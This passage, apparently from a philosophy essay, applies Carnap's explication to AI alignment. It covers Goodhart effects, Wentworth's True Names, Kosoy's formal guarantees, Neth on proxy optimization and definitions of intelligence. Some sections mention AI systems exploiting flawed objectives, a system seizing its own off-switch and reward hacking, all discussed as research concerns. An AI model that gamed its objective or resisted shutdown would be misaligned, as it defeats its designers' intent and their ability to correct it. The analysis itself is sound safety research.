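A reform may also be desirable but impossible to carry out. Cappelen argues that people have almost no control over what their words mean. He relies on semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In a standard example, "water" applied to H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry, because H₂O was what filled the rivers and lakes around the people who used the word. According to Koch and colleagues, Cappelen holds that meaning also depends on experts, patterns of use over time, and a word's history back to its introduction. He thinks these factors are too complex and unstable for anyone to grasp fully, and that no one can control them.

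Some of his critics reply that groups have more control than individuals. Koch and colleagues mention versions of externalism on which a word eventually acquires a new meaning if enough people use it for long enough as though it had that meaning. Koch calls this "collective long-range control".

Other critics, like Nado with her God of Semantics, deny that control over meaning matters. Jared Riggs argues that if everyone adopted a reformer's new use of a word, and this led to the better theories she had hoped for, she would have no reason to be disappointed that the word still had its old meaning. Chalmers agrees that a wide enough change in use will normally do what conceptual engineers want, whether or not the meaning also changes, but he considers the change in use the hardest part. He has occasionally got philosophers to adopt a term, mostly a technical one in a small community, but says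 such attempts fail much more often than they succeed.

Riggs and Chalmers seem right that reformers don't need control over meaning, but reformers still need some influence over other people's behaviour. A theorist can announce a definition, as Pinder's football pundit did, but someone who wants to change how a whole country uses "woman" or "marriage" faces much the same obstacles whether we call the aim a change of meaning or a change of use.

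### Classification procedures and a trial with a language model

Nado proposes that conceptual engineers work on "classification procedures" instead of meanings. A classification procedure is a method for deciding whether something belongs to a category. A hospital, for example, can write rules for which patients nurses should see first, and train nurses to follow them, without asking what "urgent" means in English. Conceptual engineers engineer a procedure by describing it carefully, and implement it by associating it with a word or concept and using it. Nado allows that a procedure may give incomplete or inconsistent results and still be a reasonable tool.

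In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) tried to build such procedures by giving definitions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Allen compares the method to Carnap's 1955 thought experiment in which an investigator gives a robot a definition and a description of an individual, then asks whether the individual falls under the concept.

Allen tested three definitions of "planet": a dictionary's, an early draft from the 2006 meeting of the International Astronomical Union, and the one that the meeting adopted. He also tested three definitions of "woman": a dictionary's ("an adult female human being"), Haslanger's, and one based on self-identification from Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms. For each concept, Allen took 50 positive and 50 negative examples from Wikidata, a public database. He gave GPT-4 the definition and a short description of each example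 from Wikipedia. He instructed it to argue that the example fell under the concept, using only the definition, and then to answer "positive" or "negative", choosing "negative" if it lacked enough information.

The table shows how often GPT-4 disagreed with Wikidata. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

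| Definition | Positives it rejected (of 50) | Negatives it accepted (of 50) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet: dictionary | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Planet: early draft | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Planet: adopted definition | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Woman: dictionary | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Woman: subordinate position | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Woman: self-identification | 0 | 2 | 0.96 |

GPT-4's classifications differed from Wikidata's in 18 of 600 cases, and Allen judged Wikidata wrong in 12 of them. Allen concludes that the procedures are reasonable tools for classification and that the model's written arguments can help engineers find faults in a definition or in the data.

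However, close agreement with Wikidata does not show that GPT-4 followed the definitions. The adopted definition of "planet" covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, and only eight bodies meet it, so at least 42 of the 50 positive examples should have failed, but GPT-4 rejected only one. If it had applied the definition strictly, it would have agreed with Wikidata in at most 58 of the 100 cases.

Haslanger's definition raises the same doubt. GPT-4 classified 48 of the 50 women as meeting it, although a short encyclopedia entry seldom says whether society subordinates the person it describes. One of the two it rejected was a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria. Allen counts this as the model's mistake, partly because the model misread the second condition. But GPT-4's answer also noted that the description did not say whether she was systematically subordinated, and in that case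 the instructions required the answer "negative". For most of the other women, GPT-4 presumably applied the ordinary concept of a woman, learned from its training text.

The trial therefore shows that GPT-4 could sort these examples much as Wikidata does, but not that anyone can replace one classification procedure with another by writing a new definition. People who learn a new definition may keep classifying things in the old way. To find out whether they have adopted it, an engineer has to test them on cases that fall under only one of the two concepts, such as a planet that orbits another star.

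Some other conceptual engineers want to change habits of this kind. Edouard Machery, for example, wants conceptual engineers to revise the information that people automatically recall when they use a concept. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024) suggest using language models to detect bias in prototypes, the typical examples that people associate with a concept.

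### Conditions that favour each choice

A concept may be worth keeping even if it is vague. Matthieu Queloz, in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), argues that people should judge concepts by the needs they have for them, and that they sometimes need a concept that is vague or conflicts with others. For example, a law that requires drivers to keep a "reasonable" distance lets courts take fog and ice into account. A fixed 50-metre rule would be easier to apply, but 50 metres is too little on an icy motorway and unnecessary in a traffic jam. The case for keeping a concept is strongest when people rely on its flexibility, or when several groups use it to deal with one another and none has found that it leads to serious mistakes.

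Revising a concept while keeping its old word makes sense when the word has a role in law or custom that reformers want the new concept to take over, as with "marriage". The reformers need a way to reach the people who use the word, and a legislature has more power to do this than a philosopher. They should also be able to tell people who relied on the old concept what to use instead.

A new concept with a new word suits a theory with a limited purpose and a small audience, such as Scharp's theory of truth. The theorist can define the word as she likes, and nobody else has to give up the old concept. She can also test the new concept with little risk, because she can drop it if it turns out to be no better than the old one. People who have given up the old concept, by contrast, may find it hard to tell what they have lost.

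Abandoning an old concept altogether needs the strongest case, because the concept has to be harmful or useless for every purpose people still have. Even the old concept of fish doesn't meet this condition, since cooks still have a use for it.

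## Formal definitions that an AI system will optimize

People who adopt a new concept can still overrule it when it gives an absurd result. A cook whose tart recipe called for "berries" in the botanical sense, which includes aubergines, would leave the aubergines out. An AI system that searches for whatever scores highest by a formal definition has no such safeguard unless its designers build one. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, have therefore asked more of some definitions than Carnap did.

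### Errors in a few cases

Suppose a hospital wants patients to get treatment sooner, and a program can choose among 10,000 plans. The program's designers score each plan by how much it would shorten the waiting list. For 9,990 plans, the score matches how much the plan would help patients. The other ten score highest but help nobody, because they shorten the list by removing patients who miss a phone call.

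Carnap required only that people be able to use the explicatum in most cases, and this definition works in 99.9 per cent of cases. Someone who picks a plan at random gets a bad one 0.1 per cent of the time, but a program that picks the highest-scoring plan always gets a bad one.

A weaker search falls between these extremes. Suppose the program draws *k* plans at random, with replacement, and adopts the one that scores best. It adopts a bad plan whenever it draws at least one of the ten, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

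| Plans drawn (*k*) | Chance of adopting a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The number of draws is a simple measure of optimization pressure, the strength of the search for high-scoring options. Every row uses the same definition, which misjudges the same share of plans. If the designers tested the definition by checking 100 random plans by hand, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors.

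The harm an error does depends on where it falls in the ranking. If the ten misjudged plans had been excellent ones with very low scores, the program would never have chosen them, and the hospital would have lost only any extra benefit they offered. But overrated plans tend to collect at the top of the ranking, because overrating raises a plan's score just as real quality does, so a program that selects for high scores selects for both.

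John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded it for total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel. Number and weight were proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the planners cared about. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good one when it becomes a target for optimization.

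The factory's managers produced new kinds of nail because of the definition, whereas the animals stayed the same when zoologists defined piscis. On Brun's reading of Carnap, the purpose of an explication determines which cases are relevant, so if the purpose is to give an AI system a target, the relevant cases are the ones the system will choose. But an explicator can judge how similar the definition is to the informal concept only in cases that she or her critics think of, and a powerful search may find others.

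### True Names

Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "True Name" if it keeps working as intended under heavy optimization pressure. His main example is secure electronic equipment that might leak information through stray radio signals. The engineers design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever adversary still extracts information from the radio signal with more complicated statistics.

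This is possible because correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. For example, if the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio signal *Y* is *X*², the correlation is zero, because *X* = 1 and *X* = −1 produce the same radio signal. But an adversary who receives *Y* can tell whether *X* is 0, which raises her chance of guessing *X* correctly from one third to two thirds.

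Wentworth's engineers should instead have required zero mutual information, which is defined as

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all possible pairs of values. In the example it is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) for every pair, which means that receiving the radio signal never changes the probability of any internal signal. Whatever an adversary then calculates from the radio signal, she learns nothing about *X*. The proof covers every method of analysing that signal, including methods nobody has invented yet. Church and Turing likewise needed an exact concept to prove something about all possible procedures.

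Wentworth wants True Names for concepts that matter in alignment. He considers a simple plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the system may learn to produce outcomes that only look good. It may also learn a goal that agrees with the labels during training but not elsewhere. In *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that a model can do well on the training measure yet act unsafely in a different setting. A True Name for human values, or for something that points to them, might solve the first problem. True Names for "goal" and "optimizer" might help with the second by letting researchers inspect a trained system for unintended goals.

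Wentworth admits that people sometimes solve such problems without a formal definition. Competitive markets and sellers' reputations gave people good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and used only once, seemed secure before anyone could prove it. But people also designed many markets and ciphers that failed, often disastrously. Wentworth worries that a flawed alignment method would look fine at first, and that without a True Name nobody would notice the flaw until it was too late.

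### Approximation and generalization

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that engineers can never achieve or confirm exactly zero mutual information. Two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, might both land heads, heads, tails. Estimating their mutual information from these flips would give about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. In any physical device, some faint influence will also connect the inside with the outside. The commenter compared Wentworth's solution to solving the halting problem by assuming a machine that solves it.

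Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems come from failures of generalization, not from approximation. If a proxy is close to the true value everywhere, maximizing it does little harm. To prove this, let *u*(*x*) be the true value of an option *x* and *v*(*x*) its value according to the proxy. Suppose that *u* and *v* never differ by more than *e*. Let *a* be the option that is really best and *b* the option that the proxy ranks highest. Then:

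- *u*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*b*) − *e*, because the proxy overrates *b* by at most *e*.
- *v*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*a*), because *b* has the highest proxy value.
- *v*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*a*) − *e*, because the proxy underrates *a* by at most *e*.

Together these give *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*a*) − 2*e*, so choosing by the proxy loses at most 2*e*, and the loss can be that large. If *e* = 1, the best option might have a true value of 10 and another option a true value of 8, while both have a proxy value of 9. Someone choosing by the proxy could then pick the second and lose 2.

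The bound holds however many options there are and however hard the system searches, but it depends on the largest error, not the average. Suppose the hospital's score is exact for 9,990 plans and overrates the other ten by 50 points. The average error is 0.05 points, but *e* is 50, so the bound allows a loss of up to 100 points. An alignment researcher can therefore tolerate small errors in every case. Carnap's "most cases" standard would allow large errors in a few cases, but the researcher can't, because the system might seek out those cases.

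Mutual information that is small but not zero also limits what an adversary can learn. A standard theorem, Pinsker's inequality, implies that if the radio signal carries 0.0001 bits about the internal signal, no method can raise her chance of guessing correctly by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Near-zero correlation gives no such guarantee, since in the example above she doubled her success rate even though the correlation was exactly zero. However, small leaks could add up to a whole bit if the equipment sends the same secret 10,000 times, so the engineers have to set their tolerance for the equipment's entire period of use.

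The reader was not satisfied, because a finite sample from a physical device doesn't establish even an approximate value. A reply in the same thread compared this to the halting problem, which has no general solution, although programmers can still write programs that they know will halt. Engineers can likewise design equipment whose leakage they can bound, if they know enough about how it works. Another commenter pointed out that the definition protects against an unforeseen use of a known channel, but the equipment might also leak through vibrations that nobody thought to include in the model.

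For alignment, finding *e* is the harder problem. Engineers can calculate mutual information in a model of their device, but nobody can calculate how far a formal definition departs from an informal concept on unexamined plans. The 2*e* bound gives a sufficient condition but no way to show that a definition meets it. Related questions remain open even when both values are formal. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists several, such as whether the true reward falls gradually or sharply as the formal target moves further from it, and how the loss depends on optimization pressure.

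### What makes a name true

Wentworth's post originally described True Names as sufficiently "precise". Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, objected in the comments that precision seemed far from the important feature and is, in one sense, the opposite of generality. Wentworth changed the word to "robust". Garrabrant thought this was much closer but still not right, because robustness is probably a consequence of having a True Name rather than what makes something a True Name. He compared this to describing inertia as being hard to push, which is true of a body with a lot of inertia but is not yet the physicist's concept.

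Wentworth agreed that robustness does not define a True Name, though he thought it might be enough to guarantee one. As a better way to recognize True Names, he suggests in his post that researchers try to extract the same formulation from many instances of a concept. They would then prove, and confirm by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

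Wentworth's example of such confirmation in physics is force. Someone in 1665 might have measured force by how far it stretches a spring, with no assurance that the measurement would mean anything in other situations. The law that force equals mass times acceleration provides that assurance, because it connects force with two other concepts and holds in a wide range of experiments. Carnap counted such connections towards a concept's fruitfulness, and Wentworth also takes them as evidence that the concept will generalize.

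Garrabrant's objection is practical as well as verbal. If True Names were defined by their robustness, researchers could recognize one only by exposing a candidate to strong optimization, which they want to avoid doing with a bad definition. They can test a candidate's connections with other concepts before taking that risk.

### Turner's two-way correspondence

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had earlier proposed a test that also needs no optimizer. He credits Andrew Critch with making the idea explicit to him. Theorists usually start from an intuition and look for mathematics that fits it. Turner thinks they should also check the other direction, by asking whether someone who knows the informal concept would recognize it in the formula if all suggestive names and symbols were removed.

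Turner imagines someone who has to define "gaining information" without looking it up. This person notices that people who learn things become more confident of the truth, so she defines the information gained about a hypothesis as the increase in its probability. The definition fits examples such as memorizing dates for a history class. But astronomers who were confident in Newton's mechanics became less so after measuring Mercury's orbit, and the definition absurdly implies that they lost information about Newton's theory. Someone who saw only the formula would think of growing confidence rather than information.

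Turner's remedy is to list properties that the quantity must have and then, if possible, prove that only one function has them all. For information, he lists four:

- The surer someone is of an outcome, the less she expects to learn from it.
- Information is never negative.
- A completely predictable event gives none.
- The information from independent events adds up.

The formula 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the event, meets the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because it gives 0.5 for one toss of a fair coin and 0.75, rather than the required 1, for a particular result of two tosses. The formula −log₂ *p* gives 1 bit for one toss and 2 bits for two. Apart from the choice of unit, no other function meets all four conditions.

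Turner's list of conditions works like Tarski's condition for truth or Quine's for ordered pairs. He wants a list because it divides the vague question of whether the formula captures the concept into smaller questions about whether each condition is necessary and correctly stated. People who disagree can then find out which condition they disagree about. The uniqueness proof goes further than Quine, who accepted that many different definitions of the ordered pair could meet his condition.

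The test in the other direction, which checks for surplus properties, would have helped Wentworth's engineers. Someone who saw the formula for correlation without its name would recognize two quantities rising and falling together, and would probably not think of a leak.

But recognition is a weak safeguard against an optimizer. One of Turner's examples was a contraction, which he described as a function that brings points closer together. A reader replied that this is not enough. A contraction must shrink every distance to at most some fixed fraction of its original length, such as 0.9, and the theorem that every contraction has a fixed point (a point the function doesn't move) depends on this. The function √(*x*² + 1) brings any two numbers closer together, but it has no fixed point, because its value is always greater than *x*. A person could recognize the idea in the formula and still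 overlook the condition that makes the theorem true. An optimizer that needed a function without a fixed point would find one that fits Turner's description but doesn't meet that condition.

### Kosoy's formal guarantees

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, starts from the properties that a safe AI system should provably have and then looks for algorithms that have them. She told Will Petillo in an interview that claims about whether a design is safe now rest on "hand waving philosophical arguments". She hopes for a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, so that researchers could prove that an algorithm satisfies it, or at least support that claim the way cryptographers support their conjectures. She thinks experiments alone are not enough, because a measured trend may not hold in untested conditions.

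In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy claims only that a proof would reduce the problem to "becoming confident in the assumptions of the model". Researchers would still have to check that an actual AI system satisfies those assumptions. A provably secure protocol, for example, does not protect people who use their birthdays as passwords. Turing's argument similarly left readers to judge whether a person who computes really has the limits he described.

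Kosoy also wants guarantees that hold in each possible environment and not only on average. Theorists often measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the difference between its score and the score it could have got if it had known its environment from the start. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable environments, with a best possible score of 100 in each. An agent that scores 100 in 999 of them and 0 in the last has an average regret of only 0.1, but if the last is our own world, its regret is 100. Kosoy objects to relying on the average because "in reality, we only observe one universe". Her standard therefore covers every environment instead of most of them, just as the 2*e* bound covers every option.

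A guarantee for every environment may be impossible to meet. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent has to choose between two actions. In one environment, the first action leads permanently to a high reward and the second to a low one, and in another environment the rewards are swapped. Whichever action the agent chooses, it has high regret in one of the two environments. A formal requirement that no algorithm can meet is useless for choosing between algorithms, so Kosoy looks for weaker requirements that are still strong enough to be useful.

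One of Kosoy's proposals lets the AI system hand control to a human adviser when it is unsure whether an action is safe. Steven Byrnes explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that the proof assumes the adviser avoids irreversible mistakes and at least sometimes acts optimally. In a discussion of Kosoy's 2018 outline of her programme, a critic doubted that such an adviser exists. If the system were building a nuclear reactor, a human who didn't understand reactors would not know which actions were safe. Kosoy answered that the adviser could keep a diary of their reasoning, and the system would learn to keep it too. The adviser would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how reactors work, so neither would the system. Kosoy and the critic disagreed about the assumption, not the theorem, which illustrates what Kosoy says about proofs.

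Byrnes has a more general doubt about regret bounds. He reports that Kosoy hopes a bound on regret will rule out many dangerous behaviours indirectly. For example, if seizing control of its own off-switch would make a system score badly on its objective, then a proof that the system scores well implies that it will not seize the switch. Byrnes expects powerful systems to improve their knowledge by planning and reflecting on their own thinking, and this process might itself go wrong in dangerous ways. He suspects that researchers would have to rule out those dangers before they could prove the bound. In reply to a related criticism, Kosoy said that she makes no strong claim about how future algorithms will work and claims only that such bounds are a useful requirement to impose on them.

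### Comparison with Carnap's criteria

Wentworth, Turner and Kosoy all want exact definitions for a more specific reason than Carnap gave. A claim about every option, adversary or environment can usually be established only by a proof, which requires exact terms. Carnap allowed an explicatum to belong to ordinary language, but one that did would seldom be exact enough for such a proof.

The standards for formal definitions that an AI system will optimize differ from Carnap's most on similarity to the informal concept. An alignment researcher may deliberately depart from ordinary usage, as zoologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish. But she cannot allow a large difference that she has not noticed and that raises the system's score.

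Kosoy and Wentworth also give fruitfulness a different role, treating useful theorems as a sign that researchers have found a concept that already existed. Kosoy defends expected utility, a standard way to represent what an agent values when outcomes are uncertain, partly by pointing to the large body of theory that economists and computer scientists have built on it. Several theorems derive expected utility from simple assumptions about consistent preferences, but she treats each as "a piece of evidence, not a completely watertight proof". She takes it as further evidence that a theory is on the right track if it is rich, fits with other knowledge, explains things and proves useful in practice. Carnap would probably have agreed, except that he avoided asking whether an explicatum was correct.

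Wentworth's account of True Names leaves little room for Carnap's pluralism. He writes of *the* True Name of a concept, which people should be able to extract from any of its instances. That is plausible for information, but ecologists have two good explicata of "stability", and comparing instances will not reduce them to one. Kosoy is less demanding and, like Carnap, treats exactness as relative to a task. In 2018 she compared human values to the sun's centre of mass, which is defined well enough for astronomers even though nobody has decided exactly which particles belong to the sun.

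Carnap also assumed that people could replace a concept that disappointed them, as they would a saw or a car. Kosoy warned in 2018 that there might be only one chance to get alignment right. If so, researchers might be unable to replace a definition that fails, so they have to establish much more about it before they use it. Carnap's criteria don't include a way to do this.

### Proxies that leave something out

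Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a safe target is available for what people value. Neth studies a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. All of these features matter to the state's true value, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another.

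In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not already have been at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative. The true value of a state is *x* + *y*, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. A system that maximizes *x* alone ends with *y* at 0 and *x* at about 4.25, which is also the state's value. This is a loss if both features started at 3, for a value of 6, but a slight gain if both started at 2, for a value of 4.

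So maximizing a proxy is not always worse than doing nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered a general condition for harm, but Neth shows that it establishes harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Their condition also excludes any measure of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. In the example, the condition holds if the world starts with both features at 3, but not if it starts with both at 2.

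Neth concludes from this that a measure of value broad enough to include everything that matters is too complicated for anyone to write down, while a system that maximizes a narrow, easily written one will sacrifice whatever it omits. He compares this dilemma to Goodman's 1946 objection that the results of Carnap's inductive logic depend on which predicates one starts with, and that odd ones lead to unreasonable predictions. (Goodman's best-known odd predicate is "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) Carnap agreed that people needed a further theory to tell them how to apply the logic. Decision theory likewise explains how to maximize a measure of value, but somebody has to supply the right measure.

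Neth's argument does not refute Wentworth. The theorem concerns only proxies that omit something and, as Neth acknowledges, only what happens in the long run. Zero mutual information omits nothing about the radio channel that an adversary could use, but it formalizes a narrow concept, and people can agree in advance on that concept's requirements, as they can for the concepts in squeezing arguments. One such success is little evidence that anyone can formalize human values, and Neth's dilemma is a reason to expect that to be much harder. Wentworth suggests finding something that points to human values instead of a formula for them. This would avoid having to write down the broad measure, but the pointer would need its own True Name.

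Neth considers several ways to deal with imperfect proxies. Designers could keep changing the proxy, but to know which features to add, they would have to measure the same things that led them to use a proxy. They could also stop the system when outcomes start to get worse, if they notice in time and the system lets them switch it off. Neth finds this plausible but warns that harm may be delayed or hard to trace to its cause.

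Another possibility is to search less hard. Kosoy mentions Jessica Taylor's proposal of quantilization, in which a system chooses at random from some top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. In the hospital example, a program that chose at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring plans would pick one of the ten bad ones 1 per cent of the time, and a program that chose from the top 100 would do so 10 per cent of the time. With ten bad plans, the risk can't exceed these figures wherever the bad plans fall in the ranking, so the designers need to know only roughly how common bad plans are. The drawback is that they give up some of the best plans. A 1 per cent risk may be acceptable for a hospital that can reverse a bad decision, but it would be far too high if a bad plan did permanent harm.

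## Formal definitions of intelligence and reward hacking judged by the criteria

Researchers also use formal definitions to describe AI systems rather than to direct them. They hope to use a definition of intelligence to compare systems, and a definition of reward hacking to recognize and prevent that failure. Each concept has rival definitions, so Carnap's criteria should help researchers choose among them.

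### Universal intelligence

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After reviewing many informal definitions, they wrote their own: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made each part of this definition exact.

An agent, *π*, is any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so one can represent chess as an environment that pays a reward for winning. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of *π* is

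*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all computable environments (roughly, those that a computer program could simulate). *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment *μ*, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed "reference machine". This can be any universal Turing machine, which is a Turing machine that can run every program. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

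There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data (Occam's razor). Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one.

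Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits and chess with a complexity of 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.)

| Agent | Reward in guessing game | Reward in chess | *Υ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.203 |
| Chess program | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2/4 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.081 |

The simple learner scores higher, although it is very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter similarly consider Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, less universally intelligent than a basic program that records which actions have led to reward. They reason that the basic program makes some progress in almost every environment.

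These verdicts are similar enough to ordinary judgements about general intelligence. So are others that Legg and Hutter derive: agents that act at random score badly, and agents generally score better if they remember more or plan further ahead. But the definition gives strange verdicts in some clear cases. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent could score close to the maximum by memorizing what the best agent would do for a sufficiently large number of steps. Few people would call a table of memorized actions intelligent. The table is a don't-care for someone who only wants to know what a system can achieve, but not for someone who wants to know whether the system can learn.

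The definition is exact, but no program can calculate *K* for every environment, which Legg and Hutter call its main drawback. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning roughly that a program can get ever closer to the value without knowing how close it is. This makes it hard to build a practical test, and researchers can't find laws about the intelligence of actual systems if they can't measure it, so the drawback affects fruitfulness more than exactness. So far the definition has mainly yielded theorems about ideal agents, such as AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest possible score.

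### Dependence on the reference machine

The formula has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine. Legg and Hutter considered this minor because *K* is "nearly independent" of the choice. A program written for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so switching machines increases any environment's complexity by at most the translator's length. However, each added bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of about 1,000.

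In the example above, suppose the reference machine has a built-in command for chess, so that chess has a complexity of 2 bits and the guessing game has a complexity of 5 bits. The simple learner now scores 0.8/32 + 0.1/4 = 0.05 and the chess program scores 0.2/32 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.256, so their order has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter proved that such reversals can be extreme, using a slightly different version of the measure that includes more environments and discounts later rewards. In one of their environments, the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or no reward forever. They show that some choice of weights gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. Any agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the unrewarded one scores below 0.001, regardless of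 how well either could do in other environments. More generally, they proved that for every computable agent, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights gives it almost the highest possible score. An AIXI designed for one reference machine can score almost zero on another.

A system that only predicts a sequence does not have this problem, because with a bad reference machine it makes only a limited number of extra errors before it learns the pattern. An agent may never learn, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the reference machine makes it expect disaster whenever it departs from some routine, it will keep to the routine and never discover that the expectation was wrong.

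Nobody has managed to define "natural" well enough to require a natural reference machine, without built-in chess or imaginary disasters, though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. If the rule instead required a short translator to some standard machine, someone would still have to choose the standard, and the rule may not exclude much. For example, one machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, yet it makes AIXI keep to an arbitrary routine unless AIXI expects the routine to earn less than a thousandth of the possible reward.

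The formula thus has many admissible interpretations in Naess's sense, and they rank agents differently. Naming a machine makes the definition exact, but the choice of machine must then be justified. Carnap's inductive logic had a similar weakness, since its results depended on the choice of initial predicates. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but it rejects an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor. On that view, even a natural reference machine would not justify the weights.

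### Skill and the efficiency of learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the tasks. Skill alone is not a good measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by supplying unlimited knowledge or practice. Under this definition, one system is more intelligent than another if it reaches the same skill at the same tasks with less prior knowledge and experience.

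This definition handles the table of memorized answers better. The table has a lot of skill, but its designers supplied all of it in advance, so the table presumably scores low on acquiring skill. Chollet also holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, so he doesn't try to cover every environment. He thinks researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give the AI basic knowledge similar to a human's. Somebody still has to choose the scope, much as somebody has to choose Legg and Hutter's reference machine, but other researchers can understand and criticize a list of tasks more easily than a programming language.

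Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning loses some similarity to the informal concept. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Researchers apply the definition using the ARC-AGI benchmarks, collections of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way of judging rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that if the definition becomes too closely tied to these puzzles, researchers may end up measuring an aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions in terms of performance carry the opposite risk, because existing systems may satisfy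 them trivially.

Part of the disagreement seems to be about the explicandum. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, while the adult can do far more. "Intelligent" can refer to either quality, so a definition based on one meaning will seem wrong to people who have the other in mind. Carnap's first step, clarifying the explicandum, would require saying which meaning the definition is intended to replace.

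### Ranking definitions with Carnap's criteria

Two authors have explicitly applied Carnap's criteria to intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that Pei Wang adapted them in 2019 into four criteria for a working definition. Wang defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he judges a system by its effort rather than its results, so an intelligent system can fail. Chen also reports a survey of researchers and engineers in which 56 per cent agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight definitions.

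Chen wants a definition for comparing humans with AI systems, and uses the criteria to judge six candidates. These are his main verdicts:

| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Too narrow | Good | High for humans, doubtful for AI | Poor |
| Solving complex problems | Can favour specialists | Poor: "complex" is vague | Hard to test at high levels | Excellent |
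| Maximizing reward | Permits absurd behaviour | "Reward" differs for humans and AI | Hard to compare humans with AI | Excellent |
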